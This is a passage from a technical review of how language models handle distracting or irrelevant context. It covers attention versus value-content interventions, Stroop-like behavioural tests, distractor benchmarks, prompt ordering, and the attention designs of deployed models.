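Some mistakes were misses, in which the model failed to report a true match. In the median model, attention was off target in only 16% of misses for $N = 2$, 7% for $N = 3$ and 8% for $N = 4$. In most of the other misses, either the heads' outputs already pointed to the wrong answer or later layers lost the right one. This supports the second explanation.

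Some results differ from the median. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, attention was off target in 68% of misses for $N = 2$ and 51% for $N = 3$. The criterion is also lenient, because attention counts as on target if the target's line receives at least as much as each adjacent line, even if most of it goes elsewhere. The five heads matter less in larger models, so they may not represent what the whole model selects.

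The pattern reversed when a model mistook a lure for a match. In 91 to 96% of these false alarms, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. Gong gives two reasons for still attributing these errors to the readout, even though they look like the imprecise attention of the first explanation.

First, these heads seem to search for the current letter wherever it occurred. It occurred at the target on a true match and at the lure on a lure trial, so such a head should attend to the lure on lure trials. The model then has to check whether the distance is right. Second, the model seems to have the information for this check. A linear probe at the current letter distinguished matches from lures with a median AUC of 1.00 for $N = 2$, compared with 0.63 for the model's own preference. The probe also classified 95% of the false alarms as lures.

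The argument is plausible, but it would be stronger with a comparison between lures the model wrongly accepted and lures it correctly rejected. If the model attends to the lure equally often in both cases, that attention does not explain the errors. Gong reports attention on correctly answered non-matches in general, but most of these contain no lure. The information the probe reads also peaks in the middle layers and fades towards the output, so later layers may be unable to use it.

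By the definition used here, a false alarm to a lure is a failure of selection wherever it arises, because a distractor influenced the answer more than the target did. It is still unclear whether the failure arises in the attention weights or in later steps that should have discounted the lure.

#### Sharper attention or fewer distractors

Gong also intervened on both attention weights and token content. Gong measured performance by $d'$, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 is chance. The typical model scored 2.57 for $N = 1$ and 0.91 for $N = 4$.

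To sharpen attention, Gong divided the scores of the top three heads by a number $\tau$ below 1. With $\tau = 0.67$, the median gain in $d'$ was only 0.05. To reduce interference, Gong found the 19 directions that distinguish the 20 letters used in the task and, in every layer, removed half of each non-target item's component along them. The median gain in $d'$ was 0.60. False alarms fell from 23% to 9%, while the rate of correctly reported matches hardly changed. Removing random directions had no such effect.

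The difference is large, but the two interventions are not equivalent. Sharpening increases whatever preference a head already has. For a target $t$ and a lure $\ell$, the ratio of their weights becomes

$$\frac{\alpha'_\ell}{\alpha'_t} = \left(\frac{\alpha_\ell}{\alpha_t}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Sharpening attention with $\tau = 0.67$ can help a head that attends slightly too broadly, but it makes the error worse if the head already gives the lure more weight than the target. For example, if the lure has three times the target's weight, sharpening raises the ratio to about five. A fairer test would force the heads to attend to the target.

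Removing the letters, by contrast, requires the experimenter to know which item is the target and leave it intact, so the experimenter does part of the selecting for the model. The edit also changes the keys as well as the values, so a head whose query encodes the current letter will match a lure less well and may attend to it less. To isolate content, an experimenter would have to remove the letters only from the values and freeze the attention weights.

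#### When the comparison has to happen in the weights

In a transformer with a single attention layer and no residual stream, Gong proved that precise attention to the target is useless by itself. Suppose the weights on the current position and the target position are fixed. The output that decides the answer is then a sum of one number for the current letter, $f$, and one for the target letter, $g$. For any two letters A and B,

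$$\big[f(A) + g(A)\big] + \big[f(B) + g(B)\big] = \big[f(A) + g(B)\big] + \big[f(B) + g(A)\big]$$

The left side is the total for the two matches, and the right side is the total for the two non-matches. Since the totals are equal, no threshold can put both matches above both non-matches. The model can detect a match only if its attention weights depend on whether the letters are the same.

Consistent with the proof, $d'$ stayed within 0.07 of zero in trained models when Gong fixed their attention on the current and target positions. A second layer removes the limit, because one layer can bring the target letter to the current position and the next can compare it with the current letter. Larger models have many layers, so this proof does not explain their errors.

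### Irrelevant text before a question

In SourceClash and the letter task, the distractor competes directly with the right answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* studies distractors that suggest no answer. In the paper's example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1.

One of its experiments changed content while holding selection exactly fixed. In pairs of prompts that differ by one word, the researchers replaced only the value at that word's position and kept the attention weights. The output of heads that copy words shifted towards the replacement word. In another experiment, they gave the irrelevant text the keys and values of neutral filler of the same length. The heads' total attention to that text changed by at most 0.005, but the right answer became more likely in three of the five models. This experiment held selection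 only roughly fixed, because attention could still have moved between words inside the text.

The main comparison covers all attention heads in the middle third of each model, at the last prompt position. Blocking these heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41 to 90% of the lost score in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a long irrelevant text lowered the score by 1.88, and replacing the outputs recovered about 1.0 of this (54%).

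The fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not follow this pattern. A short irrelevant text raised its score for the right answer, so there was no loss to recover. With a long text, the replacement slightly increased the loss.

This experiment doesn't separate the effects of attention weights and token content, because the replacement outputs come from a run in which both the weights and the values differ. It therefore can't show that attention matters little and content matters a lot. It does show that the middle heads' direct reading of the irrelevant text explains little of the harm. The rest may reach the last position through the words of the question, like the relay that Huynh and colleagues found with distracting images.

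#### Less support from the question

The paper then looked for heads that attend to irrelevant text and at the same time contribute less to the right answer. It calls them *intrusion heads*, and in most of the models they are mainly in the last third of the layers. Their output at the last position splits into two parts:

$$o = P + U$$

Here $P$ comes from the irrelevant text and $U$ from everything else. $P$ made words related to the distractor more likely but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. Support for the right answer fell because $U$ contributed less to it. For example, "computers" did not directly reduce support for "Berlin", but the head passed on less support for "Berlin" from the question.

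An obvious explanation is that tokens compete for attention, since a head's weights sum to one. The table shows the changes that a short irrelevant text causes. "Relation words" specify the information requested in the question, such as "capital".

| Model | Attention to irrelevant text | Attention to start token | Attention to relation words | Direct support for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
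| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.00 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.23 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.14 | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −2.95 |

In Llama and Mistral, almost all the attention on the irrelevant text would otherwise have gone to the start token, an attention sink, so competition with the relation words can hardly explain the small loss of support in these models. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen, the relation words lost attention too, so competition is a more plausible explanation. The scale of the last column differs between models, so the size of its values cannot show whether competition caused the loss.

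Some of the loss may also be unrelated to the content of the irrelevant text. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, the irrelevant text still made the distractor's words more likely, but the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably.

#### Masking ten heads

The paper next blocked selected intrusion heads from attending to the irrelevant text. If a head gives that text a total weight of $a$, blocking it changes the head's output by

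$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

The first term removes the distractor's contribution. The second comes from the softmax redistributing the blocked attention. When the blocked attention is $a = 0.2$, everything else the head contributes grows by 25%. Changing only the attention weights therefore removes unwanted content and strengthens useful content. When the researchers separated the two effects, removal accounted for most of the reduction in the distractor's influence, and redistribution increased direct support for the right answer.

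They chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded heads that retrieve useful information. On four tasks with added distractors, including arithmetic problems and questions about medical abstracts, this mask recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. That average is approximate because the paper reports two figures for the medical questions, 63% in its main results and 45% for the conditions in which it tested all its interventions. In one condition, where an added abstract had helped Pythia, the mask lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points.

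This seems to conflict with the earlier result that blocking all the middle heads did almost nothing. The selected heads are mostly in later layers, which may be part of the explanation, but the task seems to matter more. On simple factual prompts, the ten-head mask in Llama-3.1-8B raised the right answer's score by only 0.009 for short irrelevant texts and 0.015 for long ones. Blocking direct reads did little on these prompts in either set of layers, but it helped on tasks with longer inputs and distractors that looked more relevant.

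Replacing the whole residual stream vector at the last position recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. But the replacement came from a run without the distractors and was inserted near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama, when the model may already have computed its answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the distractors reduced accuracy.

### What each experiment held fixed

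All three studies found that changing attention at a late stage had less effect than changing or restoring content. They used different interventions, and only the SourceClash experiment exchanged weights and values directly.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | What was not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong, sharpening | How strongly three heads concentrate | The text and which token each head prefers | Whether the preferred token is the target |
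| Gong, removing letters | Letter information at non-targets | The text and the target's letter | Attention weights, which depend on the edited vectors |
| Jiang and colleagues, values | Values read at the answer position | The attention weights applied to them | The wording of the text and earlier attention |
| Jiang and colleagues, weights | Attention weights at the answer position | The values | Whether the values contain the right answer |
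| *The Intrusion Pathway*, blocking | Direct reads of the irrelevant text | The text and all earlier positions | Information relayed through the question |
| *The Intrusion Pathway*, restoring | The middle heads' whole output | The text | Weights and values, which change together |

The results for retrieved and irrelevant text are consistent with the same sequence of events. As the model processes later parts of the prompt, heads attend to the distractor and mix its information into the vectors at those later positions. By the time the model starts its answer, much of that information is in the values at positions other than the distractor's. Changing the last position's attention to the distractor then has little effect, while replacing the contaminated values or outputs has a large one. The original error may still have been in selection, but at an earlier position and in an earlier layer.

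The letter task fits less well, because the important heads attended directly to the lure when the model was fooled. The ten-head mask is also evidence that late, direct reads sometimes matter. The relative importance of weights and values probably varies with task, model and layer, so a single percentage for either is hard to generalise.

A better test would run two experiments on the same task. The first would change only the question, which would come after the text. The text's values would then be the same in both runs, so swapping the attention weights on the text between runs would test selection alone. The second would keep the same question but replace one word in the text with another of the same length. With all attention weights frozen, any effect on the answer would come from content.

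Changing the architecture might also help separate attention weights from token content. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) trained small models whose deeper layers could compute values partly from the original token, before attention had mixed in information from other tokens. When a layer could combine the original token with the residual stream, it learned much larger coefficients for the original token. In a model that computed its values only from the original tokens, attention in earlier layers could not affect the values in later layers, although it could still affect their queries and keys.

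## Behavioural tests of ignoring irrelevant text

Most of the experiments so far needed access to a model's internal vectors. Someone who sees only the model's answers can still add a competing cue to the input and measure how much worse the model does. Psychologists call this loss *interference*.

### The same answer with and without a rival

In the Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people name the ink colour of a printed word. If the ink is blue, the right answer is "blue" whether the word is "blue" or "red". Since the required answer is the same, a difference between the two conditions cannot come from the difficulty of seeing blue or of saying "blue". It must come from the printed word. (A word that matches the ink may also help, so without a neutral condition the difference combines help and harm.)

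In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop accuracy, word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop accuracy, word and colour conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Conflict trials answered with the word itself | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Conflict raised the error rate by 37.1 percentage points in models and 5.1 in people, a difference of 32 points. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was only 4.3 points, and its confidence interval included zero. These larger models also answered with the word itself only 8.9 points more often than people did.

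In the original task, people have to answer quickly, and they find reading easier than naming ink colours. In the text version, the models had no time limit, and a written colour label replaced the ink, so they had to report one of two pieces of text. A model that misunderstood the instruction and always reported the word would score perfectly when the word and label agreed and fail whenever they conflicted, which would look like extreme interference. Hou and colleagues did not give the text version to people, so part of the gap between people and models may come from the adaptation.

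Image versions of the Stroop test can show words in coloured ink, which text versions cannot, but they still lack the time pressure. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the ink colour or the colour the word names. Most models did much worse when the two conflicted. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the interference persisted under two wordings of the question, but its size depended on how specific the wording was.

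In the flanker task, people respond to the item in the centre of a row and ignore its neighbours. Hou and colleagues used arrows written as text. Conflicting neighbours raised errors by 12.5 points in models and 5.9 in people, but the difference was not reliable. Most of the models could not do the task even when all the arrows agreed, and conflicting neighbours can't lower accuracy much in a model that is already guessing. In the 18 models that beat chance when the arrows agreed, conflicting neighbours raised errors by 31.9 points more than in people.

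De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used rows of letters in which the middle letter determines the answer. If X and C call for one response and B and V for another, "XXCXX" and "BBCBB" require the same answer, but only the second has conflicting neighbours. Six open models were nearly perfect on rows without conflict but only about 40 to 60% accurate on rows with it, compared with 93 to 96% for people. Even when the models answered correctly, they usually gave the right answer a lower probability if the neighbours conflicted.

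De Langis and colleagues point out that the models may have had trouble finding the centre letter rather than trouble ignoring its neighbours. A tokeniser could contribute by merging several letters into one token, which would be an encoding problem. Including rows whose neighbours call for no response would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that cannot find the centre should fail on those rows too.

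### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a Stroop-like test out of definitions. One prompt presents a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer, or target, is "forest", and the distractor is "hospital". In the neutral version, a word with no strong link to either answer, such as "class", replaces "doctor". Both versions have the same target and distractor, so Wang could compare the model's preference between them:

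$$S(x) = \log P(\text{target} \mid x) - \log P(\text{distractor} \mid x), \qquad \Delta = \bar{S}(x_{\text{neutral}}) - S(x_{\text{conflict}})$$

The bar denotes an average over several neutral words. A positive $\Delta$ means that the familiar meaning interferes. For this example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had an average preference of 16.64 in the neutral version and 8.03 in the conflict version, so $\Delta$ was 8.61. The conflict reduced the model's preference for "forest" over "hospital" from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. Because the model still preferred "forest", a test that counted only wrong answers would have found no interference.

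Wang tested 11 open models, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference was smallest for words redefined as their opposites (1.16) and largest for arbitrary new meanings such as "forest" (3.97). Except for opposites, interference was greater when the model ordinarily preferred the distractor more strongly.

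Wang then tried to undo the interference in five small models by copying vectors from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt. This experiment only redefined words as their opposites, for example "small" as "big", with "tiny" as the distractor. Copying the vectors at three positions (the defined word, the target in the definition and the defined word in the question) restored 92 to 106% of the lost preference. When the vector at the target came from a different item, the preference recovered less in all 142 cases. The table shows the average changes in Gemma-2-2B's scores.

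| Source of the copied vectors | Target's score | Distractor's score | Preference for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Target's vector from another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| All three from another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

Every version of the intervention lowered the distractor's score. The two that failed lowered it the most, but they failed because they lowered the target's score even more. Measuring only the distractor's score would have made these two look the most successful.

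The experiment is less informative about how the model links the defined word to its new meaning. A vector from another item usually belongs to a different target word, so we expect "big" to lose support when the vector at its position comes from "cold". Wang notes that separating the two would require other items with the same target.

### Distractor benchmarks

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell dramatically, although telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the distractors more precisely by generating each problem from a graph of its reasoning steps. Distractors affected both which steps models chose and how accurately they did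 the arithmetic, so a wrong final answer does not necessarily mean the model used the wrong facts.

"Irrelevant" text can raise or lower the score of the correct answer by very different amounts. *The Intrusion Pathway* tested this by placing text before "The capital of Germany is" and measuring the change in the score of "Berlin". "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered the score by 2.6, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, probably because it serves as an example of the task.

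In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of distractor on 11 tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and alignment. The hard distractors were texts that a language model wrote to resemble each question without helping to answer it.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
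| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

These averages are harmonic means, so a few low scores lower them sharply. With hard distractors, Gemini's score fell from 84 to 33 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. In the document test, a false document can look like genuine evidence, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it.

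Some newer models rarely change an answer because of irrelevant information. *DERELAB* (2026) gives a model new information turn by turn and counts how often an irrelevant update leads to a wrong change of answer. On the easier problems, this happened after 36.2% of irrelevant updates for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.9% for GPT-5.1. However, GPT-5.1's confidence shifted only about 1.3 times as much after relevant updates as after irrelevant ones. Under some conditions, several other models that rarely changed their answers shifted their confidence at least as much after irrelevant updates as after relevant ones.

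A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, they define instability over $N$ questions as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

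Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on one question and falls from 90% to 50% on another. The average accuracy does not change, but the instability is 40 points.

Adding irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any test, but accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points on the tenth of questions where the text did the most harm. The corresponding drop for Mistral Large 3 was up to 53.2 points. Because answers vary by chance, selecting the worst questions would show a drop even if the text had no effect, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that drop from the runs without added text and subtracted it.

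The affected questions differed almost entirely between models. The invented words don't suggest a competing answer, so these changes are not interference in the Stroop sense. Since such words can still change a model's answer, a single question answered correctly without a distractor and incorrectly with one is weak evidence that the distractor's content caused the error.

### Length without distraction

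Adding a distractor also makes the input longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler between them. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the information and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%.

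Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The visible input then differed from the short prompt only in the distance between its parts. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 21.1 points on MMLU and by 50 points on a task of adding three listed numbers. Mistral-7B's fell by 11.8 and 34 points. Since no distractor was visible, they conclude that length alone lowers accuracy.

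Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this because masking may itself do harm. Masking leaves a long gap in the prompt's position numbers, which models do not encounter in training. In models that rotate queries and keys, the gap alone can change attention scores.

Liu compared filler hidden by a mask with the same filler left visible. The task was to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost always right when the filler was visible, but only about half the time when it was masked. Blank space also reduced performance. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of it lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, compared with 57.5% for visible neutral filler and 53.9% for masked filler.

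This is good evidence that neither masking nor blank space isolates the effect of length. It does not rule out that length affects reasoning, because Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, and Du and colleagues found their largest losses in much longer prompts.

Liu also filled prompts with statements in the same format as the target. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In shorter prompts, most of the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code, while statements about other things had little effect. Accuracy also fell more when the target received less attention, but Liu did not change the attention to test whether it was the cause.

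If two statements give the river different codes, nothing in the prompt indicates which is right. With one conflicting statement in a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the probability of the code counted as right typically fell to about a quarter of its value in the short prompt. A model that always gave the code in the later statement a probability of 90% would produce a similar result, because the code counted as right would get 90% half the time and 10% otherwise, for a geometric mean of 30%. The experiment therefore shows that the statements compete, but not that the model failed to ignore one it should have rejected.

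### Moving the question

Models usually do worse when the question comes before the text, although this order should help them pick out the relevant parts of the text as they encode it. In *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024), older models averaged 36.4% with the question first and 49.9% with the text first.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found a similar gap in 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice reading tests, accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options and 54.5% when it came after them. When the passage came last, removing it made almost no difference to accuracy. The models could still repeat the options accurately, so they still had access to them.

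Ok and Lee blame the causal mask, which prevents options placed before the passage from attending to it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. Copying the options' vectors from the passage-first order into the options-first order raised it to 60.5%, which suggests that the problem was partly in how the model encoded the options. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is well below the accuracy with no passage at all, so the blocking must also have harmed performance in some other way.

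Testing whether a question changes how a model encodes later text requires a control for other changes in wording. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), asking for a word's last letter before showing the word made that letter easier to decode from the word's vectors in all 16 models, compared with a neutral sentence. But changing the text before the word from "The word" to "In the word", which asks nothing, had about as large an effect. Asking for the word's length made the length easier to decode in all 16 models, even compared with this stricter control.

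#### Asking twice

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compared placing a question before and after an image, rather than a text. Four of the five open models tested were less accurate with the question first. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of linked questions only if every answer is right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question before the image and 35.1% with it after. Gemma-3-27B showed no clear difference.

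Putting the question before the image changed how the model encoded the image. When the researchers converted the image's final vectors into words, more of the words related to the question. But the position where the model answered attended much less to the question when the image came between them. To test whether this mattered, the researchers blocked the answer position, in every layer, from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

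| Blocked from the answer position | Question before the image | Question after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model answers from the question only when the question comes last. The knockouts show that the answer position draws directly on different tokens depending on whether the image or the question comes first. But they acknowledge that the image positions can still relay information about an early question. Similarly, when the question comes last, its tokens can pass on information about the image, which would explain why blocking the image then had no effect even though the model was surely still using it.

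Putting the question both before and after the image gives better evidence about where the fault lies. The causal mask prevents the second copy from changing the image's vectors, so they are the same as when the question comes only before the image. Accuracy on NaturalBench still rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. The image's encoding was therefore good enough for the higher score, and the loss with a single early question must have arisen after the image was encoded. Padding in place of the second copy did not help, and a short cue recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

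On NaturalBench, the second copy did not beat putting the question last. It did score higher on Winoground, a harder test of matching images with captions (37.5% against 31.8%).

#### Repeating text prompts

For text, the benefit of repetition depends on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, so that it appeared up to five times, and found no significant improvement in five models. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt, which lets every token in the second copy draw on the whole first copy. When the models did not reason step by step, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

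Repeating the prompt helped most on artificial tasks, such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.3% to 97.3%. The second copy of the list comes after the question, so the attention heads could mark the right name as they encoded it. They could also use the second copy to select more accurately from the first. The answers fit both explanations.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that this is because models often restate the question in their reasoning. Even without such reasoning, repetition lowered MMLU accuracy in two of the three models in *PARTREP* (2026), by 2.2 and 1.1 points.

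### Locating the fault from answers alone

Suppose a model is asked who has the key and correctly answers "Anna", but switches to "Ben" when the prompt also says that Ben has the map. The statement about Ben may have changed how the model encoded the statement about Anna. Alternatively, the attention heads may have selected the wrong name, or the right name may have reached the final position but the readout favoured "Ben". The model gives the same two answers in all three cases, so the answers alone can't distinguish between them.

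When irrelevant text lowers the right answer's score, internal measurements can also contradict the natural interpretation that the model paid attention to the wrong thing. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the middle-layer heads that pick out likely answers mostly avoided the irrelevant text.

A difference in scores between two models is just as ambiguous. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the question came before the text, swapping the text's vectors from the middle layers between the two versions changed performance by only 3 to 22% of the gap between them. Swapping the vectors at the few positions after the text accounted for 42 to 49% of the gap in three of four cases, and for more than 100% in the fourth. A benchmark would have shown that post-training changed performance,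 but not that most of the change lay outside the encoding of the text.

The causal mask prevents later text from changing the vectors computed for earlier text, so testers can rule out some faults without access to the model's internals.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A rival statement or neutral filler of equal length, placed after the target | The target's vectors | A change in the target's encoding as the cause of the difference |
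| Two different requests after the same text | All the text's vectors | Loss of any information that the model can report for either request |
| An early question, with or without a second copy after the text | The vectors of the text and the first question | The text's encoding as the cause of errors that the second copy corrects |

Du and colleagues' recitation test is close to the second comparison. If the prompts were identical up to the final request, a model that could recite the facts must have encoded their wording, even when it failed to solve the problem. But it may not have encoded the relationships between facts needed for the solution. None of the three comparisons separates selection from readout, because both can change at the positions that follow the added text.

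## What can be measured in deployed systems

The company that runs a model, or anyone who downloads an open one, can measure much more than a tester who sees only the model's answers. What they can measure also depends on the model's design. Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on models in which every attention head gives every earlier token its own weight, and many current models no longer work that way.

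### Three levels of access

| Access | Attention weight | Contribution | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, where the design has weights | Yes | Yes, including in the live service |
| User of open weights | Yes, on their own copy | Yes, on their own copy | Yes, on their own copy |
| Customer with an interface | No | No | Only the total effect of text they can change |

A provider can run every kind of experiment described so far, as Anthropic did in its feature analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user of an open-weights model can do the same on a copy, but a company that hosts that model may use different software, lower precision or hidden instructions.

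Running the copy can also be difficult. According to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot has released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory.

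A customer sends text and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens. Weights and contributions never leave the provider's computers.

### Recomputing weights that fast code discards

Even a provider does not normally have the attention weights on file. For a text of about a million tokens, a single head has some 550 billion of them, or 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention code therefore works through the keys and values in blocks, and keeps only a running average and a running total of the exponentials. Suppose the first block has total $Z_1$ and average value $o_1$, and the second has $Z_2$ and $o_2$. The code combines them as

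$$o = \frac{Z_1 o_1 + Z_2 o_2}{Z_1 + Z_2}$$

and then discards the individual scores. The best-known method of this kind is FlashAttention. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, describes its result as mathematically identical to that of ordinary attention, so the shortcut does not change what a head selects.

A researcher has to recompute the weights to see them. Most open models have a slower mode that builds the full table, which is practical for short texts. For long texts, it is more efficient to save the queries and keys and recompute only the rows of interest. The row for the position where the model answers has about a million weights per head, or 2 megabytes. Each weight is $e^{s}/Z$, where $s$ is the token's score and $Z$ is the final total.

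### When the service computes something slightly different

Recomputed attention weights match those of the live service only if the queries and keys match, and providers often store keys and values at low precision to save memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a September 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that keeps most of its cache in a four-bit format. Before scaling, this format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so a component of 2.4 becomes 2 and one of 2.6 becomes 3. This rounding can change both how well a token matches a query and what information the token passes on.

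DeepSeek trained the model with this rounding in the later stages of training and reports only a marginal loss of performance. A researcher who ran this model at full precision would therefore be measuring a different system from the one DeepSeek trained. When a host adds the rounding after training, the full-precision copy is the original model, and the deployed service differs from it.

Many large models are also *mixtures of experts*, which contain many alternative MLPs per layer and send each token through a few of them. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), differences between serving and training software can send identical inputs to different experts. This changes the encoding. During training, DeepSeek recorded which experts the serving software used and made the training software use the same ones. Researchers could do the same when replaying a logged conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)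 describes code that makes training and serving agree bit for bit.

Another shortcut weakens the argument that a document's stored vectors are the same for every question that follows it. To save computation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs only the last stretch of a prompt, one attention window long, through the upper half of its layers. Computing the local keys and values in those layers exactly would require a stretch 20 times as long. A longer question moves the start of the stretch, so the local vectors for the document's final tokens can depend slightly on the question's length. DeepSeek found the shortcut's effect on performance negligible, but a researcher who relies on the causal mask to hold the encoding exactly fixed should switch the shortcut off.

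### Shared keys, windows and merged tokens

In most current models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted attention designs in 101 models, nearly all of them open, in September 2026. Sixty-five shared keys and values this way, and only three mainly used the classic design, in which each head has its own. Heads that share keys and values still have their own queries, so each head's attention weights can still be measured. But editing a stored key changes the attention of every head that shares it, so an experimenter who wants to change only one head has to give that head its own copy.

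DeepSeek-V4 goes further and uses a single vector $c_j$ as both key and value:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot c_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, c_j$$

Elhage and colleagues called selection and content separable because the query-key and value-output products share no parameters. Here, both products depend on the matrix that produces $c_j$. The model could still reserve some components for matching and others for content, but an edit to the stored vector affects both selection and content unless the experimenter freezes the attention weights.

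*Sliding-window* layers give a weight of exactly zero to every token beyond a fixed distance, but information from those tokens can still arrive indirectly through earlier layers. With windows of 128 tokens, 20 layers could in theory relay information across about 2,500 tokens, although DeepSeek cites earlier work that found the effective range to be much shorter. Most models with sliding-window layers also have some layers that attend to the whole text.

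DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring tokens into one cache entry. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 20 of the 41 long-range layers in the smaller version, V4-Flash, use one entry for every 128 tokens. "Anna has the key" and "Ben has the map" could easily fall into the same entry, and a head in such a layer then couldn't attend to one sentence without the other.

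A token's contribution still has a definition. Each entry is a weighted sum of its tokens' vectors, so apart from a rescaling step, token $r$ in entry $e$ contributes

$$\alpha_{ie}\,(S_r \odot C_r)$$

where $C_r$ is the token's own vector and $S_r$ holds its merging weights. There is a separate merging weight for every component, so no single number says how much attention the token received. The model also computes the merging weights when it processes the text. If a question comes later, it cannot change them, and a detail lost in the merging is an encoding fault.

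Experiments that swap one token's value also need adjusting, because the cache no longer holds an independent entry for each token (*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, 2026). The experimenter has to replace the token's vector before the vectors are merged, then rebuild the entry.

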